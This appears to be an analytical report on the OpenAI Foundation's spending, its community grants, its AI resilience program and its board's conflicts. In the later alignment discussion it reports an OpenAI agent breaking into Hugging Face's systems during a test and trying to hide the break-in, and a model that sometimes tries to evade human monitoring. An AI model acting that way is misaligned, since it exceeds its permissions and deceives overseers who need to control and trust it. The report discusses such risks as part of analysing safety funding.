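Much of the case for spending quickly comes from the Foundation's own staff. Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity, which also caused serious harm until societies developed building codes, fire departments, circuit breakers and independent testing. He says those protections took millennia to develop for fire and decades for electricity, but must be developed within years for AI. Siddarth and Zaremba argue that there is unusually little time to prepare the economy and that "we cannot afford to waste time waiting for certainty." On this view, a dollar spent on a safety institute or a pandemic detection system in 2027 can do more good than several dollars spent in 2040, because the institutions that needed the money may have failed by then.

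Taylor's defense of the recapitalization, that it would bring the nonprofit large resources "before AGI arrives", supports the same conclusion, because it holds only if the Foundation spends the money in time. A nonprofit that expects AGI within a decade and gives away $1 billion a year would have paid out less than half of the $25 billion by the time AGI arrived. It would have given up much of its possible gain from enormous success by OpenAI in order to get money early, and then left that money in stock.

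The Foundation also has a financial reason to spend quickly, or at least to sell shares, because nearly everything it owns depends on one company. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes. Competition could lower the stock price. So could an AI accident, which would also make resilience work more urgent and leave the Foundation with less money when it was most needed. The Foundation could sell $25 billion of shares over the next few years, hold the proceeds in safer assets and still make grants slowly. It would give up some growth if OpenAI did well, but it would keep most of its stake.

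One argument for spending slowly is that the Foundation is still building its staff. In March 2026 it was hiring program heads and a finance chief and still looking for an executive director. Taylor noted that Trefethen had overseen more than $500 million in grants at his previous employer, the funder Coefficient Giving. If life sciences received half of the $25 billion, he would be responsible for 25 times that amount. Staff who have to award money faster than they can examine proposals tend to choose big, familiar institutions, and small fields may not have enough trained researchers to use a sudden increase in funding well.

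Slow spending also leaves time to learn. Trefethen points out that almost all of the more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs tested in clinical trials since 2000 failed or had unwanted side effects. The Foundation is backing five approaches at once, expects some negative results and plans to adjust as they come in. If it committed several billion dollars in the first year, it would have much less left for whichever approach turned out to work. Siddarth and Zaremba likewise propose starting with pilots for worker retraining, where the evidence is mixed. Zaremba's history of electricity also supports speed less than he suggests, because the codes and testing bodies came after people had seen how wiring failed, and rules written earlier would probably have missed a lot.

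The case for spending quickly is stronger for the resilience part of the commitment than for most of the medical research. If an Alzheimer's treatment arrives five years late, patients who needed it sooner lose a great deal, but it still helps everyone who gets the disease afterward, whereas a system for detecting engineered pathogens is of no use against an outbreak that happens before it is ready.

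Medical data may be an exception. Mahajan and Trefethen expect many of the remaining breakthroughs in disease to come from combining new AI models with more observations of the world. Better models can't do much to shorten the time it takes to follow patients or measure hundreds of tumors, but they may make analysis cheaper. That is a good reason to pay for data collection early and leave some of the analysis for later.

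By mid-September 2026 the Foundation had announced at least $225 million for life sciences and at least $130 million for resilience, so the published awards don't show resilience funding moving faster. The approvals missing from the table could change that balance.

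## What did OpenAI's nonprofit commission ask for, and what did the People-First AI Fund support?

The Foundation's first grants after the recapitalization went to groups such as youth orchestras, newsrooms and community organizers, not to medicine or AI resilience. The grants stemmed from the advice of a commission that OpenAI set up in April 2025, when it still planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business.

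OpenAI (2025) announced the commission on 2 April, saying its board wanted to understand the hardest problems nonprofits face and how its own nonprofit could best use its resources. The board promised only to "consider" the advice. It did not ask the commission whether the nonprofit should keep control of the company, the question that most worried OpenAI's critics.

Two weeks later, OpenAI (2025) named four advisers and a convener, none of whom came from AI research. Dolores Huerta co-founded the United Farm Workers union. Monica Lozano had published the Spanish-language newspaper *La Opinión* and led an education foundation. Robert Ross had run the California Endowment, a health foundation, for more than two decades. Jack Oliver, a lawyer and investor, had co-chaired the ONE Campaign against poverty. The convener, Daniel Zingale, had advised California governors of both parties and had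 also worked at the California Endowment.

The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) had 90 days and heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations through seven listening sessions, written submissions and private conversations. OpenAI often cites a figure of 7 million Americans, which is the number of people those organizations represent, not the number consulted. Most of the organizations are Californian, and three are foundations that commissioners had started or led. They also include outspoken critics of OpenAI, such as LatinoProsperity and TechEquity, and a few groups that study advanced AI, such as the Alignment Research Center.

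### The recommendations and OpenAI's response

The commissioners delivered ten recommendations in July, mostly about what kind of institution the nonprofit should be. They wanted it to share decisions with the communities it funds and to act less like a conventional foundation. None of the recommendations included a dollar amount. The commissioners asked only for a "substantial" commitment, and OpenAI chose the $50 million figure for the community fund, although the Chronicle of Philanthropy credits the commissioners with recommending it.

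OpenAI's directors thanked the commissioners for their "extensive work and engagement" but did not accept or reject any particular recommendation. The table therefore matches requests with later actions on the same subject, which OpenAI may have taken for other reasons. In April 2026 the OpenAI Foundation hired Anna Makanju, previously a vice president at OpenAI, to lead a program that helps nonprofits use AI. In October the foundation joined the Rockefeller Foundation in a $50 million open call for cities that want to improve public services with AI.

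| What the commissioners asked for | What OpenAI or the Foundation did |
|---|---|
| A binding "people-first" charter | None announced |
| Fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets | Gave the nonprofit a 26% stake and a warrant, but published no valuation of the rights it gave up |
| An independent board, accountable to the attorneys general | Kept nonprofit control; in January 2026 the nonprofit and the company still shared all but one director |
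| A fast emergency fund for civic groups | Promised $50 million the day after the report came out; made the first awards in December 2025 |
| Investment in health care, education, housing and local organizing | Made community grants; opened the call for cities; announced the $250 million jobs program |
| Public education about AI | Made it a priority of the 2025 fund, but not a separate one in 2026 |
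| Long-term grants based on trust, and term limits for grantmaking staff | Gave mostly unrestricted grants; no term limits announced |
| A "Philanthropy Corps" of researchers and others to help nonprofits use AI | Started Makanju's program |
| Permanent channels for community feedback and dissent | Revised the 2026 fund after feedback; no permanent advisory body announced |
| Independent safety research and outside testing | Started the separate AI resilience program |

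"None announced" refers to the Foundation's public statements, and it may have internal rules that it hasn't published.

OpenAI's board settled the largest issue on 5 May, when it agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. That was less than three weeks after it named the commissioners and more than two months before they reported. Newsday led its coverage of the report with the commissioners' view that AI is "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern and that the nonprofit should stay in control.

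In their report's chapter on priorities, the commissioners wanted the nonprofit to pay for independent safety research and for adversarial testing, in which trusted outsiders deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave. They did not include this among their ten recommendations. The fourth refers back to the priorities and names several, including worker power and public literacy, but leaves out safety. The board could have followed the recommendations fairly closely and still spent very little on safety.

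The commissioners also wanted an independent report card a year later on how OpenAI and its competitors were doing. They didn't name anyone to write it, and the commission disbanded after delivering its own report.

### The first $50 million

OpenAI published *A $50 million fund to build with communities* the day after the report, saying it was "answering the call from the Commission". The commissioners had described an emergency in which community groups were losing their funders, and they wanted money to reach these groups without slow grant cycles or cautious reviews.

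The fund that opened on 8 September focused more on AI than on the emergency. OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) invited proposals on public understanding of AI, economic opportunity, and "community innovation", meaning projects in which residents help decide how their community uses AI. Applicants did not need to be using AI already.

Applicants had to be US public charities working mainly in the United States, with annual budgets under $10 million. OpenAI said it would "primarily" consider those with budgets over $500,000, which made it harder for the smallest neighborhood groups to get money. It excluded centers inside larger institutions, such as universities, and organizations that planned to pass the money on to others. Excluding the latter shut out many community foundations, although the commissioners had recommended working through them.

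But the grants were unrestricted, so a recipient could spend the money on rent or salaries instead of the project in its application. This flexibility may have been more useful than the fund's three themes to a group that had just lost another funder.

The OpenAI Foundation says it awarded $40.5 million to 208 organizations in December 2025, an average of about $195,000 each. Outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final decisions, according to the Associated Press report in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). The foundation counts nearly 3,000 applicants and the Associated Press reported more than 3,000, so about 7% received a grant. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described the awards as OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment at the time.

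The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received a grant of $90,000, a tenth of the group's annual budget. It proposed to study two possible apps, including one that would record rehearsals and match the conductor's comments to the relevant clips. Lindsey Nova, the executive director, mentioned in the application that her staff already used ChatGPT for drafting. She told the Associated Press that she was shocked to win.

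The Foundation gave the other $9.5 million to six recipients in spring 2026, at the board's direction. The average grant was about $1.6 million, eight times the December average. Five of the six recipients work in health. One of them, Every Cure, looks for new uses for existing medicines with an AI system that scores about 3,000 approved drugs against some 18,500 diseases. Another, the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research, would have been ineligible for the open call because it is part of Boston Children's Hospital. These grants look more like an early version of the life sciences program than like help for struggling community groups.

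### The second $50 million

The second round opened in June 2026 with different priorities. OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* lists them as community support services (such as legal aid and help with public benefits), community arts and cultural organizations, and community journalism and media. The Foundation now made some community foundations and other groups that pass money on eligible, though it would not give them unrestricted grants. It kept the earlier budget limits for everyone else but expected to favor organizations with budgets between $1 million and $8 million.

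On 1 October the OpenAI Foundation named 163 recipients in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The average grant was about $307,000, more than 50% higher than in December 2025.

In New York, JustFix is exploring AI tools that help renters understand their rent records and respond to eviction cases. The Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina helps schools claim public money for students' mental health care. The Foundation reports that, with AI handling some office work, the institute's partner schools doubled their revenue from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and tripled the number of students receiving care. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable and test an AI companion for people new to jazz.

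Grantees can use any company's AI tools, or none, and the choice of provider does not affect who gets a grant. This partly addresses the suspicion that the fund exists to find customers for ChatGPT. But applicants had to show "a genuine interest" in exploring AI, so a legal aid group that had decided against using it would have had a weak application. OpenAI also benefits when more organizations get used to AI, even if some choose a competitor.

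None of the grants that the Foundation or the press has described in either round was for AI safety research. Neither call for applications listed it as a priority, and both excluded university centers, where some of that research takes place. A few grants for AI literacy or journalism may help people recognize AI's risks, but that is different from making AI systems safer. In the week of the first awards, OpenAI's for-profit business opened a $2 million call, separate from the fund, for research on AI and mental health, a topic closer to safety.

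### Did OpenAI buy goodwill?

A week after OpenAI announced the commission, a coalition petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets. Its members included LatinoProsperity and the California Teamsters, according to Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI*. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, Fred Blackwell, the foundation's chief executive, urged Bonta to keep more than $300 billion intended for charity from enriching shareholders and investors.

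OpenAI named its commissioners six days after the petition. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* that the company was recruiting prominent figures just when it needed support for removing the nonprofit's control. Goldman also noted that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, wanted the board to use the commissioners' advice "well before the end of 2025", which suited the restructuring schedule.

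The fund's schedule supports this suspicion too. Applications closed on 8 October 2025, the recapitalization closed on 28 October, and the Foundation announced the winners in December. So in the last weeks before the attorneys general agreed not to object, about 3,000 nonprofits were waiting to hear whether OpenAI would give them money. That gave them a reason not to criticize it in public, though it is hard to know how many would otherwise have done so.

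If the $50 million was an attempt to buy goodwill, it was a small one, about 0.04% of the roughly $130 billion in stock that the nonprofit received. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, called the first grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money". Catherine Bracy of TechEquity told the Chronicle that the Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion.

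Some of the sharpest criticism came from outside California's nonprofit world. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for debating how to do the most good, Erich Grunewald called the awards a "PR-optimized list of donations" in a discussion of *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants* (2025). Another commenter thought the only criterion was to reach as many politicians' constituencies as possible. The mix of recipients does make good publicity, but the constituency theory fits the second round less well, since its 163 grants left out 15 states.

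OpenAI rejected the coalition's case in May 2025. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accuses the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles. OpenAI did not answer the Chronicle's questions in January 2026.

The commissioners defended their independence, writing that they had initiated every meeting themselves and on their own terms. They acknowledged that some communities had been skeptical of the process. While the restructuring was still under review, they also made recommendations that were inconvenient for OpenAI, calling for continued oversight by the attorneys general and a fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets. Ross later told the Chronicle that there was an "epic struggle between mission and profit" inside the company.

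PICO California, a network of faith and community organizers, belongs to the coalition and received $450,000 from the fund, more than twice the average grant. Joseph Tomás McKellar, its executive director, said the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities. PICO planned to stay in the coalition and keep pressing the Foundation, but the demand he described was for more grants, so its focus may have shifted from who controls the money to how much is given out.

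OpenAI also lost goodwill during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor. It subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal messages about their organizing and funding. Advocates saw this as intimidation, and Ross called it "distressing".

There is fairly strong evidence, mostly from timing, that OpenAI had a public relations motive for the fund. The evidence that the fund changed the outcome is much weaker. OpenAI made its biggest concession, keeping nonprofit control, two months before it promised the money, and leading members of the coalition were still attacking the Foundation after the first grants. Any effect was probably greater among the thousands of applicants that had never joined the coalition.

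## What counts as AI resilience, and how much of it is alignment research?

The OpenAI Foundation's community grants have gone to other causes, so any money it gives to AI safety will probably come from its AI resilience program. In his June essay, Zaremba, who heads the program, defines AI resilience as "the ecosystem approach required to mitigate the risks of AI", so that society can get the most from the technology. This means protections around AI systems as well as inside them. He starts with biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, and expects to add other areas. The Foundation's jobs program is separate.

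Zaremba compares AI to fire and electricity to argue that no single invention made either safe. After Edison's Pearl Street power station began lighting Manhattan in 1882, electric shocks killed workers and bystanders. Cities debated giving up electricity but instead added one protection after another.

He applies the same reasoning to alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. OpenAI's early staff believed that a good outcome for society depended mainly on solving alignment. Zaremba still calls it critical, but "only one part of the puzzle". He said more bluntly in an interview for *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) that "there is no way to align fire" and that people need to be resilient to the outcomes. Heath takes the word "resilience" as a sign that Zaremba and OpenAI are comfortable presenting AI's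 advance as inevitable.

The electricity comparison favors alignment research more than that remark suggests. Cities needed fire departments, but they also needed insulation and circuit breakers, which are parts of the electrical system itself and so are more like making a model safe than setting up a fire department.

### How each area would reduce risk

In biosecurity, the Foundation prefers defenses that work even if nobody knows which pathogen is coming. Most vaccines and laboratory tests target known germs, so someone could use AI to design a new one that evades them. Air cleaning can protect against both known and new germs. Filters trap the particles that carry viruses, and far-UVC lamps use a type of ultraviolet light to disable germs in the air.

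In *Ending respiratory infections*, Ransohoff, Petty and Sok (2026) explain why air cleaning works best alongside medicines. They run Intercept, a $500 million philanthropic fund for air cleaning and for drugs or vaccines that prevent many respiratory infections at once. An outbreak shrinks only when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each person would otherwise infect three others, shrinking the outbreak requires preventing more than two-thirds of infections.

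Suppose a new shot protects 90% of the people who take it, and 60% take it, which Ransohoff and colleagues consider a realistic ceiling. The shot would block 54% of infections, so each infected person would still infect about 1.4 others. Air cleaning would then have to prevent about 28% of the remaining infections to bring that down to one. If the shot didn't cover an engineered virus, air cleaning would have to block the full two-thirds of infections. That would take very wide adoption, and even fire sprinklers have reached only about 40% of US commercial buildings. Air cleaning as common as sprinklers would slow such an outbreak but not stop it.

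In cybersecurity, Zaremba plans to focus on organizations that can't afford to protect themselves as large companies do. A small water utility, for example, may run old control software that its few employees have never had time to check. An AI system can read the code, find a flaw and draft a fix for them to test. The utility is safer only once someone installs the fix, ideally before an attacker finds the same flaw. Such operators have long lacked money, staff and time for security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), and AI tools can make up for only some of that.

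Of the four areas, only model safety deals directly with how AI systems behave. Zaremba worries about models that deceive people or pursue goals beyond their design. He wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy them safely, and further advances in alignment. In March the OpenAI Foundation had also mentioned stronger industry standards.

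An evaluator might give a model a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, make it appear that nobody is watching, and see what the model does. Outsiders are useful here because a developer in a hurry to release a model has reasons to test lightly or explain away a bad result. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had begun letting four outside organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This arrangement is with the company and is not a Foundation grant. Evaluations like these can expose a misaligned model, but researchers still have to work out how to fix it.

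Research on young people reduces risk less directly, because it helps children only if companies, lawmakers or parents act on the findings. Researchers might compare the friendships and schoolwork of teenagers who use chatbots a lot with those of teenagers who rarely do, over several years. Zaremba wants such evidence to shape safety standards for AI products and to help schools and families decide when children should use them.

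### Which resilience grants are public

In June, Zaremba promised to disclose the program's first grants, worth more than $130 million, "soon". On 1 October, the AI resilience link on the OpenAI Foundation's website still led to his essay instead of a list of grants. The Foundation has been more open about its other programs. It named every recipient in its October community round. Mahajan and Trefethen also named several of the dataset projects they are funding, including OpenADMET, which will publish data on how the body absorbs possible drugs.

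One resilience grant is public because its recipient, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, announced it. SecureBio is receiving $17.2 million for an early-warning system that reads all the genetic material in samples of wastewater and nasal swabs, so it can detect pathogens that nobody thought to look for. The grant is meant to cut the time from sample to usable result from fourteen days to three, and to extend the swab program to three more cities. If infections were doubling every three days, they would grow about thirteenfold in the eleven days saved. SecureBio expects to save most of that time through better logistics and automation, not new research.

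SecureBio also tests AI models for biological risks, but it can't use this grant for that work. The whole $17.2 million therefore belongs under biosecurity.

The OpenAI Foundation also backs Intercept, along with Stripe and Anthropic, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy, but the amount of its award is not known. The money could have come from the Foundation's resilience program, which air cleaning fits, or from its life sciences program, which seems a better fit for Intercept's plan to take at least two therapies through early clinical trials.

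The table sorts these awards using two definitions of alignment research. The narrow definition covers only research on making AI systems pursue intended goals. The broad one covers all of Zaremba's model safety area, including outside evaluations, deployment checks and standards.

| Foundation money | Amount | Area | Alignment, narrow definition | Alignment, broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
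| SecureBio's early-warning system | $17.2 million | Biosecurity | None | None |
| Intercept | Undisclosed part of $500 million | Biosecurity or life sciences | None | None |
| Rest of the grants Zaremba mentioned in June | About $113 million, if they included SecureBio's | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |

Alignment's share of the money with a published recipient and amount is zero under both definitions, but the table has only one such grant, to SecureBio. If the June total was exactly $130 million and included that grant, alignment could have received anywhere from nothing to 87% of the total under either definition, so the data can't yet show whether the choice of definition matters. The table may also be missing grants that other recipients have announced.

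Outsiders would need the recipient, amount and purpose of every grant to calculate a useful share for alignment research. Even then, an unrestricted grant from the Foundation to a group that both evaluates models and does alignment research would be hard to classify, because the share would depend on how the group spent the money.

### OpenAI's cyberdefense offer and other company money

OpenAI, the company, also gives in several of these areas. Its largest offer is $1 billion for cyberdefense, announced in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), recipients get support and subsidized access to Daybreak, the company's AI tools for cyberdefense, but no cash. OpenAI wants recipients to use the full $1 billion within six months, by about early March 2027.

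The company is starting in the United States and giving priority to water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and the people who maintain open-source software. It is also running a pilot that gives public agencies and water systems hands-on training along with access to Daybreak.

A dollar of access is worth less than a dollar in cash to most recipients, and it probably costs OpenAI less than a dollar to provide. The company hasn't said whether it values the access at list price or at cost. If it spent 40 cents on computing for every dollar of access at list price, an offer made up entirely of access would cost it $400 million. "Subsidized" may also mean discounted rather than free, and access that nobody uses costs OpenAI almost nothing. Organizations have to apply, and OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, warns that applying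 doesn't guarantee funding or access to the models.

A utility can't use Daybreak credits to hire an engineer or buy a competitor's product, as it could with a cash grant, and if it builds its security around Daybreak, it may become a paying customer when the credits run out. The help can still be valuable. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical assistance. It reports that their teams developed patches and confirmed fixes while the water systems kept running.

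OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar offer in biosecurity. According to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026), the British government is putting £100 million into a new laboratory, and the two companies are contributing up to £200 million in credits and model access rather than cash.

The company's cash grants are much smaller. In September it invited proposals for $5 million in research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Experiment Already Running* (2026). It had announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers three weeks earlier. In November it promised another $2 million to a research network on AI and children, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. In August, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company chose 14 projects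 on economic opportunity and "societal resilience", a phrase very close to the name of the Foundation's program. Those projects share $1 million, according to Chalfant's *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026). OpenAI was also one of seven companies behind $12.5 million for open-source security, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in March.

The clearest example of OpenAI money going to external alignment research is also from the company, which gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, an international fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The gift is less than 1% of the stated value of the cyberdefense offer.

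### Should the money go to alignment or to outside defenses?

Defenses outside AI systems, such as air filters in schools, protect people no matter who built the dangerous system. If OpenAI solved alignment for its own models, a terrorist could still use another company's model to help make a pathogen, and the filters would work just as well against it. Aligning a model with its user's intentions may even make misuse easier, because the model would then do what a malicious user wants. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can look for a model that won't. SecureBio therefore wants defenses that "don't depend on any single company's safeguards". In SecureBio's tests, leading models now outscore every human expert who has taken them, even in the expert's own field.

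Another reason to favor outside defenses is that, as Zaremba points out, AI companies already invest heavily in model safety. They have the most capable models to study and a commercial reason to make them reliable, whereas no company earns much by monitoring a city's wastewater for unknown viruses. Outside funds for alignment are small by comparison. The Alignment Project had £27 million (about $36 million) after OpenAI and other new partners joined, according to UK AISI, which created it. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 to support safety research and independent evaluations, has a little over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Adding a few million dollars to either would barely change the total spent on making AI safe.

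The same figures can also support giving more to alignment, because even a modest grant would greatly expand work outside the companies. A quarter of the $130 million is $32.5 million, nearly as much as the entire Alignment Project. OpenAI said it contributed to the project because no single organization can ensure that AGI is safe, and because independent researchers can pursue ideas outside the leading companies. Independent researchers are also freer to publish bad news about a company's models and to work on problems that won't affect its products for years. UK AISI warns that methods that work on today's models may fail as systems become more capable.

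A more basic objection is that outside defenses may not hold against an AI system that is both misaligned and more capable than the people trying to stop it. Unlike a fire, such a system could look for whatever those people had failed to protect.

Suppose society has ten weak points, each with an independent 90% chance of being secure. An accident that strikes one of them at random causes damage 10% of the time. An attacker that can try all ten succeeds about 65% of the time, because the chance that every defense holds is only about 35% (0.9^10). Making each defense 99% reliable would reduce the attacker's chance to about 10%, but a more capable attacker might find an eleventh weak point that nobody had considered.

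One incident shows how the two approaches overlap. The Straits Times reported that during a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what it had done. Stronger security at Hugging Face might have kept the agent out. But the agent's attempt to hide the break-in is an alignment problem, and a more capable agent would probably be better at hiding what it did.

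Some defenses also rely on aligned AI. A water utility that lets an AI system inspect and repair its control software has to trust the system not to introduce new problems. Daybreak's basic service uses OpenAI's mainline models, and on the day OpenAI announced the $1 billion offer, it also unveiled GPT-6 Astra, a model it said sometimes tries to evade human monitoring. If companies come to believe that society is well protected, they may also put less effort into making their models safe, even though current defenses cover only a few of the ways AI could cause harm.

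The better use of the money depends partly on which danger comes first. In the near term, people misusing AI to make biological weapons seem a more immediate threat than an AI system escaping human control, which favors early warning and clean air. Clean air would be worth having even without an attack, since Ransohoff and colleagues estimate that healthy people already spend 15 to 25 days a year ill with respiratory infections. But if AI systems become able to outwit the people overseeing them, the systems' goals will matter much more than filters and software patches. Alignment research may take years to produce usable methods, so the Foundation can't safely put off funding it until that danger is obvious.

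Neither Zaremba's definition nor the original pledge sets a minimum for alignment research. Even 1% of the full $25 billion commitment would be $250 million, about seven times the Alignment Project's £27 million.

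## Who decides what the OpenAI Foundation spends?

The OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors have the final say on its grants, including how much of the $25 billion goes to alignment research. They rely on a small staff that the Foundation began hiring in 2026. Nine of the directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, whose products some grant recipients would examine.

### One grant, from application to payment

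The award with the clearest record is the $450,000 that PICO California, the network of faith and community organizers, received from the first community fund. PICO applied through an open call in the autumn of 2025, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the application was in many ways simpler than those other funders require. The directors had 208 awards to approve after the outside advisers' review, so they probably worked from a list that other people had prepared. They chose the recipients of the fund's last $9.5 million more directly.

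Outsiders know much less about grants from the larger programs. The table compares PICO's grant with the $17.2 million SecureBio is receiving for its pathogen early-warning system.

| Step | PICO California, community fund | SecureBio, AI resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Application in an open call | Not public |
| Staff review | Not public | Presumably by Zaremba's program; details not public |
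| Outside review | Outside advisers; names and scores not public | Not public |
| Executive approval | Not public | Not public |
| Board decision | Board made the final choice; votes not public | Not public |
| Announcement | By the Foundation, December 2025 | By SecureBio |
| Payment | Date not public | Date not public |

The executive step is missing partly because the executive director's job is unfilled. The director is meant to oversee the Foundation's grantmaking, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026), but three months into the search the Foundation had named no one, according to *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (Inside Philanthropy, 2026). Sam Altman signed the nonprofit's 2024 tax return in November 2025 as its president and chief executive, so he was then the top executive of both the charity and the company. Whether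 he reviews individual grants is not public.

A board committee may also be involved. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI requires members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, but it doesn't describe the committee's work. OpenAI did not respond in January when the Chronicle asked what formal system it had for making grants. In mid-2026 the OpenAI Foundation's home page had a sign-up for updates but no application form.

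### Who runs the programs

Taylor named five senior staff members in March 2026. Trefethen, the head of life sciences, and Robert Kaiden, the chief financial officer, came from outside OpenAI. Kaiden had held senior jobs at Deloitte, Twitter and the travel company Inspirato. Zaremba and Makanju came from OpenAI. Jeff Arnold, the director of operations, was an early OpenAI employee and has also held senior posts at Oracle and Dropbox.

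An outsider therefore runs the program least likely to embarrass OpenAI. A failed Alzheimer's trial would have little bearing on ChatGPT, but a grant to evaluate AI models may produce bad news about the company's main product. Zaremba, who would recommend such a grant, helped found the company. His record is somewhat reassuring, since he has publicly pushed for rival labs to test one another's models for safety, according to Inside Philanthropy.

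Under the California memorandum, OpenAI Group must also provide, without charge, the staff, research, AI models and other support that the Foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This could give the Foundation technical advice that few other charities could afford, though some of it would come from people whose employer has an interest in the result.

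### The directors and their overlap

As of October 2026, the Foundation had these eleven directors. The pay column comes from OpenAI's tax return for 2024, the latest year for which this report has individual figures, so it is blank for directors who joined later.

| Director | Background | Also on OpenAI Group's board? | Pay from related companies, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Chief executive of Sierra, an AI company | Yes | $140,000 |
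| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | $65,638 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | $140,000 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Yes | $140,000 |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency | Yes | $99,030 |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners | Yes | |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes | $127,500 |
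| David Vélez | Head of the digital bank Nubank | Yes | |
| Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY | Yes | |
| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | No, non-voting observer | $53,494 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | No, non-voting observer | |

Only Desmond-Hellmann has run a large grantmaking foundation. The two bankers joined in July, as OpenAI prepared for a possible listing in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Their experience is more obviously useful for selling shares than for choosing which medical research to fund, but the Foundation will also have to sell shares.

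When the recapitalization closed in October 2025, seven of the eight Foundation directors also served on the company's board. The attorneys general wanted more separation, and the Delaware Department of Justice required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the head of the safety committee, not sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met that condition about six weeks before the deadline, but by then Vélez and Vince had joined both boards, which raised the number of shared directors from seven to nine.

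OpenAI's account of its structure says a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation, and the California memorandum likewise refers to a "current" director. Moving someone who already sat on both boards would have reduced the number of shared directors by one, but OpenAI added Christiano instead, which left that number unchanged. Even so, *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under the agreement, accepts that his appointment met the minimum requirement.

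### Pay, shares and conflict rules

The 2024 return lists the outside directors as working five hours a week for the nonprofit and none for its related organizations. But those related organizations, which are mainly OpenAI's businesses, provided all their pay. It ranged from $53,494 for Kolter, who joined partway through the year, to $143,702 for Lawrence Summers, who has since left. The related organizations paid Kolter even though the attorneys general relied on him to be separate from the company's board. The return predates the recapitalization, so the arrangement may have changed.

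Altman holds no equity in OpenAI, according to Inside Philanthropy. The tax return doesn't show whether the outside directors hold any. OpenAI would have to disclose their holdings in a public filing to list its shares, but its draft filing is confidential.

Directors' other investments have drawn more criticism. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, and says Altman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. It also objects that OpenAI has been negotiating to buy power from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion, and that Taylor's company Sierra is an OpenAI partner. A financial interest doesn't prove that a director influenced a deal, since directors with a conflict can abstain. These are company deals, not charitable grants, but the same people would have to recognize and manage conflicts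 over grants.

According to the 2024 return, the nonprofit has a written conflict-of-interest policy, requires directors to disclose their interests every year and monitors compliance. It reported no grants that year to directors, key employees or companies they controlled. The California memorandum requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent and allows only independent directors to serve on its audit, pay and nominating committees.

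"Independent" here means only that directors aren't employees or managers and that the Group's own board has found that they have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. Directors who also serve on the Foundation's board can still qualify. The memorandum requires annual training for these shared directors on their duties to each board, but the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. The memorandum doesn't require shared directors to step aside when a grant could hurt the company. The written conflict policy may require this, but the tax return shows only that the policy exists.

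The Foundation's tax status also affects whether it can do business with its insiders. A private foundation generally can't, even on fair terms, but a public charity can if the insiders receive no more than fair value. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity.

### What the Foundation can make the company do

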